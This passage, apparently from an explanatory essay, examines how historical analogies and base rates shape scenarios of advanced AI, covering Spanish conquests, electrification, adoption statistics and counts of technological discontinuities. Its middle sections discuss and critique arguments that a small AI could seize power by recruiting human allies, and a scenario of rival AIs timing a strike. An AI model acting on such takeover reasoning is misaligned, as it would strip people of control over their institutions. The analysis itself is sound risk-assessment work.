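# Building scenarios for advanced AI from historical analogies and theories of history

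## What a historical scenario of advanced AI is, and how one is built

A scenario is a description of a course of events, with or without a probability. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to think through how powerful systems could affect economies, armies and ordinary work. Many of these scenarios draw on history. A writer may model the arrival of AI on a conquest, the spread of electricity, ten thousand years of economic growth, or a general theory of how societies change. The resulting scenario depends on what happened in the past case and how much of it the writer kept.

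The word "scenario" came into planning from theatre and film. Herman Kahn, of the American research organisation RAND Corporation, used it for his hypothetical stories about how nuclear wars might unfold, reportedly because it emphasised the story more than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's complaints about confusion suggest. They concluded that a scenario is a possible and plausible narrative about the future and the outside forces that shape it, and that it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a well-known scenario about AI.

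A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. This forecast gives a probability and a date without telling a story about how events unfold.

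### Takeoff and deployment

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades to centuries for a slow one, months to years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, so growth reaches about 19 per cent a year before it reaches 100 per cent. Even 19 per cent would be faster than anything economists are used to.

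Deployment is the spread of AI into use by firms, governments and the public. ChatGPT, for instance, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capability can exist in a laboratory before it is deployed, and deployment can come well before any measurable effect on jobs or output. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the three stages separately. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

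Events in 2026 have made these distinctions practical. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should revisit their longer timelines once AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own or automated more than half of AI research. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The length of tasks that leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and may have been doubling faster more recently. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would grow from five hours to three working weeks in about 32 months. Sarma and colleagues estimated that if the faster pace lasted, AI could carry out week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027. It was harder to tell how much AI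 research was already automated, because the laboratories keep the most informative data to themselves, but in February 2026 the developer OpenAI described a new model as "instrumental in creating itself". An agency that starts a three-year programme today has to make an assumption about whether AI will pass either threshold before the programme ends.

### What a writer takes from the past

A historical analogy is an inference that AI will resemble a past case in one respect because the two are alike in others. The comparison with nuclear weapons is among the most common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Both technologies have civil and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and both draw great powers into competition. Some authors infer from these similarities that an international agency like the one for atomic energy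 could oversee AI. Critics reply that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, and is developed in large part by private firms.

An analogy can also be deliberately narrow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a lesson about transparency from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data, but adds that AI need not follow the same trajectory and that AI companies need not have the same motives.

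A reference class is the set of past cases to which a planner assigns the new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If hospitals abandoned two of ten earlier medical technologies, the base rate of abandonment in that class is two in ten. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) connects such counting with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, in which a planner sets aside the details of the case and uses the statistics of cases "similar in relevant respects". With the inside view, the planner reasons from the specific plan and its obstacles. Scenario writers tend to take the inside view because a story needs specific details.

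A theory of history is a general account of what drives large social changes and the order in which they happen. Modernisation theory, which dominated American social science in the 1950s and 1960s, is a cautionary example. Its proponents believed certain forces had made the West modern and expected those forces to produce the same result in every other country. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman blames their failure on overconfidence that these forces would repeat themselves regardless of human choices or chance events.

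Stylised history keeps a few broad features of the past and drops the exceptions and failures. One example is "New machines destroy jobs, and then new industries create more." This may be fair for a whole country over a century, but it leaves out the towns where no new industry came.

### Five steps and an invented example

The literature contains more than two dozen methods for building scenarios. To build one from history, a writer usually picks a past case or a theory of history, matches its features to those of AI, adjusts for the differences, decides how fast events unfold, and writes them out in order.

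Suppose a health ministry wants to know how AI that diagnoses patients and proposes treatment would spread through its hospitals. (The ministry and its figures are imaginary.) An official picks the case that comes to mind, computerised patient records, which took twelve years to spread from the first hospital to half of all hospitals. The match looks good because both technologies handle information, change what doctors do at the bedside and require retraining.

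The official then adjusts for the differences between the two cases. Patient records needed cables and machines on every ward, while the AI would run over existing connections. The official estimates that installation took half of the twelve years, and so subtracts six. A capable system might also help with its own introduction, so the official halves the remaining six years to three. The scenario mostly follows from that estimate. Three hospitals start using the system in the first year, and the ministry issues safety rules immediately. Half of all hospitals use it by the end of the third year. In the fourth year there is a serious misdiagnosis, and the rules limit the damage.

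The twelve years came from the past case, but reducing them to three took two judgements that did not come from the historical record: how much of the time installation took, and how much of the remaining time AI would save. A colleague who thought that installation took a quarter of the time, and that AI would save a third of the rest, would subtract three years for each and get six.

Jewell and Cherp instead start by defining the target (what is to happen, on what scale, where and by when), and only then look for several past cases that involve the same kind of social process and causal mechanism. Gilman offers a check on the last step, writing the sequence of events. Gilman argues that historical outcomes come from deep structural forces, the choices of people and institutions, and accident. The official's story includes a structural force, the existing network, and one well-timed choice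 by the ministry. It leaves out choices by others, such as a doctors' union refusing the system, and accidents, such as an epidemic in the second year.

### Staying close to the record

An empirical distribution lists the outcomes observed in a set of cases and how often each occurred. Suppose the ministry's archive covers ten earlier technologies. Hospitals abandoned two, and the other eight reached half of all hospitals after 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 22 years. Of those eight, the two that took 11 and 17 years had safety rules before the first serious accident, and the other six had the accident first. Three questions show how closely a scenario follows such a record.

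The official's figure of three years falls outside the observed range, since the fastest technology took six. That alone proves little, because if AI were a ninth draw from the same process, it would have a one-in-nine chance of beating the previous fastest. But three years is half the old minimum, and the figure rests on guesses about installation and self-help that nobody has checked against the other seven cases.

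Events in a set of scenarios should occur about as often as they do in the historical record, a test that can hardly be applied to a single scenario. If the ministry writes five scenarios, the hospitals might keep the AI in all of them, even though the base rate of abandonment is two in ten. Five independent scenarios drawn at that rate would include no abandonment about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the omission could be chance. Twenty would include none only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01), so the more likely explanation would then be that the writers prefer not to write about failure.

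The order and combination of events in a scenario should also be checked against the historical record. The official's scenario needs rules to come before accidents and the technology to spread in under ten years. Of the eight historical cases, two had rules before accidents and three had spread that fast, but none had both. This is thin evidence that the two don't occur together, because even if they were unrelated, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of finding no case with both. Still, the official should explain how the ministry would get its rules in place early when the technology is spreading so quickly.

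Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, put a question of this third kind to real scenarios. They took the histories of technologies such as coal power, nuclear power, passenger jets and cars, and fitted to each an S-shaped curve,

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

where K is the level at which growth levels off, b the steepness and t₀ the midpoint. The time from 10 to 90 per cent of K is then ln 81 / b. For the regions where each technology first took hold, they compared how far it grew, adjusted for the size of the energy system, with how long the growth took. The eight points lay close to one line, on which duration accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in (logged) extent. They then did the same for low-carbon power in climate scenarios. Other researchers had complained that such scenarios ran faster than history. Wilson and colleagues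 found them conservative: the technologies ended up small for the length of time they spent growing. With so few data points they treat the result cautiously, but it is a useful warning that a scenario can also stray from the record by being too tame.

Sarma and colleagues call human-level AI unprecedented and historical analogies for it of limited value. If they are right, all such tests could mislead, because a scenario that matched the record perfectly might be the wrong one. Jewell and Cherp respond to a similar objection about energy, where critics say that strong policy and falling costs will make change faster than in the past. They answer that policy and falling costs shaped the past too, along with the resistance that held them back, so the question is whether and why the combined result should now differ. The same question applies to the hospital scenario. Delivery over an existing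 network may already have helped some of the ten technologies, in which case the record includes its effect. A technology that helps to install itself would be new, so the case for three years has to rest mostly on that ability.

Some uses of history avoid the problem because they don't require the past case to closely resemble AI. For example, Hatz found that many authors use the nuclear comparison to borrow concepts, to learn what would fail for AI, or to make ambitious proposals possible to discuss.

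### Stress tests and weighted planning

How much a departure from the historical record matters depends on what planners want the scenario for. Jewell and Cherp distinguish "plausible", "feasible" and "probable" with the example of Anna, who may cross a lake. Her crossing is plausible if she could get a boat and learn to sail, feasible if she has a boat and is learning, and probable if she has a boat she can sail and needs something from the other shore.

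A stress test checks whether an institution would withstand a particular bad event, so its scenario need only be possible. In its 2026 test, the US Federal Reserve (2026) examined which of 32 large banks would run short of capital in a hypothetical severe global recession, with American unemployment climbing to 10 per cent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, said the severely adverse scenario "is not a forecast", according to regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026). A separate baseline scenario is in line with a survey of private forecasters.

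Unlike stress testing, dividing money and effort among several futures requires probabilities. Say the ministry would lose 60 million if the AI reached half its hospitals within three years and the staff were untrained, and that early training would prevent the loss. If that future has probability p, the training is worth at most 60p million, which is 30 million at one chance in two and 3 million at one in twenty. A stress test of the same scenario would show that untrained staff would not cope, whichever probability was right.

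In climate research, one scenario slipped from the first use into the second. Studies often labelled RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway, "business-as-usual" (E&E News, *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say*). Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the next set of scenarios for climate models. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, they now judge the emission levels of RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, implausible, given cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. They keep a high scenario for exploring severe risks and expect it to be less likely than the middle ones, but they attach no probabilities to any of them. A city can still learn something by testing a sea wall against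 the old worst case, but a government that took it for the expected path would overestimate how hard its climate targets are to reach.

Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also present the case against relying on it too heavily. Money spent on speculative futures can't be spent on present problems, and an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any sum. They therefore favour investments that are useful in every scenario, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Probabilities then matter less, though two such investments may still compete for the same budget.

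## Single past cases as models: the Spanish conquests and electrification

Published scenarios of advanced AI often start from a single past case, as the official in the invented hospital example did. Two cases have been especially influential. Writers who think AI could seize power cite the conquests of the early sixteenth century, in which a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down empires of millions of people. Writers who expect AI to change the economy slowly cite the electric motor, which took about forty years to make American factories noticeably more productive.

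### Three conquerors as precedents for takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human governments without people's consent. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), offers three counterexamples to a common argument for doubting that this could happen. The argument is that a new AI would start out in a laboratory with little money and no army, so it would need godlike technology to overpower everyone else.

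In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, whose capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. He entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him for mounting an illegal expedition, he defeated it and enlisted the survivors. An uprising drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, but Cortés came back with local allies and took the city in 1521.

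Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at their first meeting, gave orders through him for months and later ruled through puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, fighting states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

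From these campaigns Kokotajlo draws four premises:

- The conquerors began with a tiny fraction of the wealth and manpower of the states they attacked.
- Their technology and political skill were better than their opponents', but not by much.
- They knew little about the region when they started.
- They were divided among themselves. Cortés fought other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign, and so did Pizarro.

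He infers that a small AI with a similar advantage might take over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances".

The argument depends mostly on the premise about modest advantages. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men still died in battle and gunpowder ran short. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Spaniards had another advantage, and guesses it was experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and often misjudged them.

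In the AI version of the story, the system might have better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, and it could work through people. It would not need swarms of tiny robots. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end its advisers are the real rulers.

### Allies, smallpox and failed expeditions

Historians object most to the idea that the conquering force was small. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in size.

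In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo rejects the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, a refuge and knowledge of the country. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that local people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. In a later book, reviewed by the history website Not Even Past, he goes further and argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre of the lords of Cholula, a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books on the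 conquests, Dyck calls it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated such large armies.

Kokotajlo agrees that allies did most of the fighting. Kokotajlo's 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror starts small, wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. The dispute is over who was using whom. If the Tlaxcalans were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy, then the victory was largely theirs, but that does not explain how the Spaniards ended up in charge.

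Part of that explanation, according to Carballo, is that states in central Mexico usually took tribute from the cities they defeated and left them to govern themselves, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain was beginning to impose. Even so, Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. In Peru, the Spaniards did not complete their control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. A scenario based on these cases should therefore include partners who misjudge what the newcomer wants and allow decades for the last stage, unless the writer has a separate reason to expect it to go faster.

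The alliances also weaken the premise about ignorance. Cortés himself knew little about Mexico, but his interpreters, guides and allies knew a great deal.

Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox reached the Mexican coast in April or May 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and Tenochtitlan that September or October (McCaa 1994, *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*). It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after eighty days on the throne. A new Aztec ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them. Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do so, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. But smallpox also killed leaders on Cortés's side, including the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stand by the Spaniards after their defeat.

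Historians disagree about how many people died in this first epidemic. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) put the toll at 5 to 8 million in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*. Francis Brooks called the outbreak mild. McCaa rejected that view after checking Brooks's sources against a wide range of Spanish and Nahuatl texts, and concluded that the death rate was several times higher than in Europe but probably below one half. Even deadlier epidemics began in 1545 and 1576. They came too late to explain the fall of Tenochtitlan, but they may help explain why nobody later drove the Spaniards out.

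Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck both sides, that the final assault was still a hard fight, and that Afonso succeeded without a plague. He has also argued that even if disease had cut Aztec strength by nine-tenths, an invader outnumbered ten thousand to one would still have been outnumbered a thousand to one. Critics answer that a state that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls much further than its population. For a time Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests happen at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading several histories.

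The Mexican campaign can't settle this disagreement. Cortés failed to control Tenochtitlan on his first attempt, before smallpox reached the city, and succeeded on his second, after it had. But he also had far more allies the second time, so nobody can say how that attempt would have gone without the epidemic.

Afonso's campaign therefore matters to the argument because it took place without an epidemic. Jason Sharman, a scholar of international relations, gives Kokotajlo some support by arguing in *Myths of military revolution* that European expeditions overseas lacked the innovations that transformed war inside Europe. Other military historians think the gap in the Americas was much wider, since horses, steel and disciplined infantry were old in Europe and Asia but new there. Sharman's work also poses a difficulty for Kokotajlo. According to *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess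 in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of his book, Europeans won mostly small coastal footholds in Asia and Africa and built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. Afonso's conquests fit this pattern, since he took ports and had an advantage in ships. None of the three cases therefore shows a modest advantage winning an empire without an epidemic.

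Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He had never heard of Afonso when he began the essay, but he predicted from the other two cases that he would find a third, and he did. This is some evidence that the conquests were not a fluke, but weaker evidence about how often such ventures succeed, because he was looking for another success.

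Many Spanish expeditions failed. A table in a Macmillan textbook lists four to North America. Juan Ponce de León died after a battle with the Calusa people of Florida, sickness and attacks destroyed Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's settlement, and Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had failed to arrest Cortés, lost his expedition in a shipwreck. Hernando de Soto searched in vain for another Peru. Dyck describes a failure closer to Kokotajlo's cases. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of Cortés's campaign, set out to take the northern part of the Inca empire. His expedition had a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes and then found that a rival Spaniard had already founded a town at Quito.

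The success rate depends on which of these expeditions count as attempts. If all five failures count, two out of seven succeeded, those of Cortés and Pizarro. Asked about failed conquistadors at his talk, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that no other empires there were on the scale of the Aztecs' and Incas'. On that view, the four North American expeditions don't count as attempts, and the rate rises to two out of three. Neither figure is a usable base rate, because the seven expeditions don't come from a complete list.

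Kokotajlo's main claim holds in a narrower form: a small group with a modest advantage can end up ruling a much larger society if that society is already divided and the group finds allies who underestimate it. He thinks the conquerors' advantage came from experience. No AI has experience of taking over the world, so to extend the claim to AI he suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. He adds that if the conquerors had no such advantage in skill, the conclusion is even stronger, since an AI would not need one either. That follows only if the other causes of the conquests would also be present for an AI. If smallpox and a local war made up for the missing skill, the AI would need a substitute for them.

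The same conquest can yield different scenarios. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes rival groups of AIs deciding when to strike. A group that waits grows stronger but may lose the most accessible resources to a competitor, and one that can count on human allies may move earlier. This scenario is based on the rivalry between conquerors, and Kokotajlo's on their small numbers. The historical record doesn't show which feature AI would share.

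### Why factories were slow to gain from electric motors

Other writers compare AI with technologies that spread through the whole economy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz considers it closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to a weapon, as Iskander Rehman notes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries can use them but the benefits come only after many further inventions and changes.

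The best-known account of the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to know why computers had spread through American firms without any visible rise in productivity, and he found a similar puzzle in the history of electric power. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

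The delay came from how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts that ran beneath the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, rather than in the order of the work. When owners first bought electric motors, they generally used them to turn the old shafts, which saved some energy but changed nothing else.

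The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines to suit the flow of materials, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and many owners had old ones that still worked. They also needed engineers and architects who could design the new kind. Cheaper electricity from large utilities after about 1914 made the change more attractive.

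David calculated that the growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. This association doesn't prove that motors caused the gain, because other things also changed in American factories that decade. David also warned against taking the comparison between computers and electricity too literally. Still, his argument did fairly well as a forecast. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, a few years after he wrote, although it slowed again about a decade later.

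The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses such histories to explain why some countries overtake others. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading a general-purpose technology widely matters more than inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's large supply of mechanical engineers, who could put new machine tools to work in many industries. Electricity plays little part in his explanation because it raised productivity too late to account for the rise. He expects AI's effects on productivity to take similarly long, so he advises governments to train a broad base of people who can apply it.

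Ding's evidence is stronger than a single analogy in that his cases vary in outcome, while Kokotajlo's three all end in success. Ding compares three industrial revolutions and includes countries that led in new industries without becoming the leading economy, such as Japan in electronics. But three revolutions are few, and all of them took place at the pace of human engineers and managers.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

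The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the electricity case directly to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over decades, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms start using them, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. They argue that each step has its own speed limit, and that faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the last one.

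They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but when outside researchers tested it on hospital records, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such products slowly, and regulators may slow adoption further. Organisations also have to redesign their work around a new technology before they gain much from it, as factories did with electricity.

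In a September 2025 follow-up guide, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They also conceded an important difference from electricity. A company can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, because the devices and networks already exist. But they argue that people and organisations still take much longer to change how they work.

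In November 2025 the two published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until very capable general AI arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This gives the electricity analogy a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for a historical pattern to apply. The analogy covers systems that people have to fit into their organisations. It may fail for systems that can reorganise the work themselves, which are also the systems Kokotajlo has in mind when he writes about conquest.

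### Adoption has been much faster than its effects

People have taken up AI far faster than factories took up electric motors. Motors took about twenty years to go from under 5 per cent of factory drive to half. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026 reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, about one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

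These numbers measure different things, however. A weekly user may have asked one question, for free, on a phone bought for other purposes, whereas electric motors' share of factory drive measures equipment that owners have paid for and installed. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to comparisons between AI and the personal computer, citing an American survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of adults used generative AI but the technology assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

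Early studies also found much smaller effects on jobs than one might expect from the number of users. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official employment records. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their data ended in 2024, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

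Software should be among the first industries to show large gains from AI, because programmers adopted it early and can deliver their products online. A September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, so there was no sign that users wanted correspondingly more software.

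A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that coding takes up a share s of the work needed for a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180 per cent), and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases in a given time is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. If a little over a third of the work is coding, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and getting approval, nearly tripling coding speed would increase releases by only 30 per cent. Even infinitely fast coding would increase them by only about 56 per cent. The study didn't test this explanation, and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. But the calculation shows the same problem as in the factory that had an electric motor but kept its old shafts, where one part of the process improved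 and the rest did not.

The figures therefore support the mechanism in David's account better than his timetable. A 30 per cent rise in releases within a few years of AI coding tools becoming common is already quick compared with the dynamo. Less than four years of data also cannot distinguish a delay of ten years from one of forty, since both would begin with wide use and small effects. The rate at which firms speed up the other two-thirds of the work would be more informative. AI can already help with testing and review, whereas electric motors could not design the new factories. If firms use AI for this, the gap between code and releases could close much sooner than the gap between motors and productivity did.

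Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a broader test of whether AI still fits the pattern of past technologies. He expects the pattern to hold if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, and considers a break more likely if change overwhelms them within months. His list of past upheavals includes writing, the printing press, the Black Death and the internet, and he observes that institutions eventually absorbed all of them. This is only partly reassuring, because absorbing the printing press took decades, and an institution may do or suffer a great deal of harm before it adapts.

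In an interview for Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, calls past technological revolutions poor guides to the speed and scale of AI. She says comparisons with the printing press or the Industrial Revolution can make people feel that they already know how to handle the change, when experts don't agree on whether AI can reliably follow human intentions. She adds that governments know little about the most advanced systems, especially unreleased ones, and lack the technical staff to oversee them.

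The user figures support Rosen's point about speed much more than the figures on releases and wages do. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, so planners have little reason to assume it will also take forty years. Her objection is weaker against the idea that firms will have to reorganise as factories did, because faster adoption doesn't mean they can skip that step. Her warning about false comfort applies to planners who are sure AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. An agency that expects decades of gradual change and gets ten years will have too few trained staff.

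### Collecting only the cases that fit

Instead of relying on a single case, the economist James Miller has compiled a catalogue of precedents for thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. Under the heading of unequal power, he lists Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in 1917, the East India Company and rabbits in Australia. He also includes Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board dismissed him. Another heading covers the tendency to seek power whatever one's goals, with examples from revolutionary movements, religious orders, government agencies and cancer cells.

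Miller wants to show that fears about AI extend familiar patterns of harm and are not just fantasies. The catalogue does that reasonably well, because it lists many cases of a small, well-organised group taking over a much larger society.

The catalogue can't show how often the pattern holds, because Miller chose each case for its fit. It includes Cortés but not Alvarado, and it lists the ports the Portuguese took without mentioning the much larger states they never conquered. It presents Napoleon as a strategist whom no coalition could easily match, although, as Miller acknowledges, a coalition eventually defeated him. Adding more cases chosen in the same way would not make the catalogue a better guide to frequency. To estimate that, Miller would have to define a class of attempts before knowing how they ended, such as all Spanish expeditions to the American mainland before 1550, and record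 both failures and successes.

Lists of slow technologies have the same weakness. A writer may have chosen electricity, steam and the computer because their long delays are famous.

### What one case can establish

A single case can show that something is possible. The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a small group can come to rule a large society without overwhelming force, though this group had many allies and a weakened opponent. The factories David studied show that a powerful technology need not raise output quickly once firms can buy it.

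A single case is very weak evidence of how often something happens. Suppose a planner drew one attempted conquest at random from a complete list, and it had succeeded. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this would rule out only success rates below 5 per cent. A case chosen because it succeeded rules out only a rate of zero. Similarly, one delay of forty years shows that such a delay can happen, but not whether most delays are longer or shorter.

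Cases are most useful for the mechanisms they reveal, because a planner can check whether the same conditions exist today. For a takeover like the one in Mexico, the planner would ask who is discontented enough to ally with a powerful AI system or its owners, what they expect in return, and whether they could withdraw their support later. For a slow deployment, the planner would ask which parts of the work AI has not yet changed and who would have to approve the change. Rehman similarly recommends that analogies open up new possibilities and not dictate probabilities.

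A defence ministry could therefore use the Tlaxcalan alliance to design a stress test in which a faction inside the country accepts help from an AI system and then loses control of it. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on retraining this decade would need to study many technologies besides the electric motor to judge how likely a forty-year delay is compared with a ten-year one.

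## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies

Single cases such as Cortés and the electric motor can't show how often a technology leaps far ahead of its past progress. The research group AI Impacts set out to count such leaps because its members disagreed with other AI researchers about whether AI would advance this way. The group reasoned that a leap in AI would give less warning than gradual progress and be more likely to shift power to whoever made it.

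AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts a measure many years ahead of its earlier trend. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo did most of the work. Kokotajlo also wrote the essay on the conquistadors.

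### Measuring a jump in years

The team takes the last record before an advance, works out how fast progress had been until then, and calculates how long it would have taken to reach the new level at that pace. If y₀ is the old record, set in year t₀, y₁ the new one, set in year t₁, and r the earlier progress per year, the discontinuity in years is

D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀).

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new device reaches 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the device is 95 years early. Where progress has been exponential, growing by a steady percentage each year, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the records.

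A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. A discontinuity is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record lies well outside any plausible continuation of it. Deciding this is a matter of judgement. The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can affect several trends.

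| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
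| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
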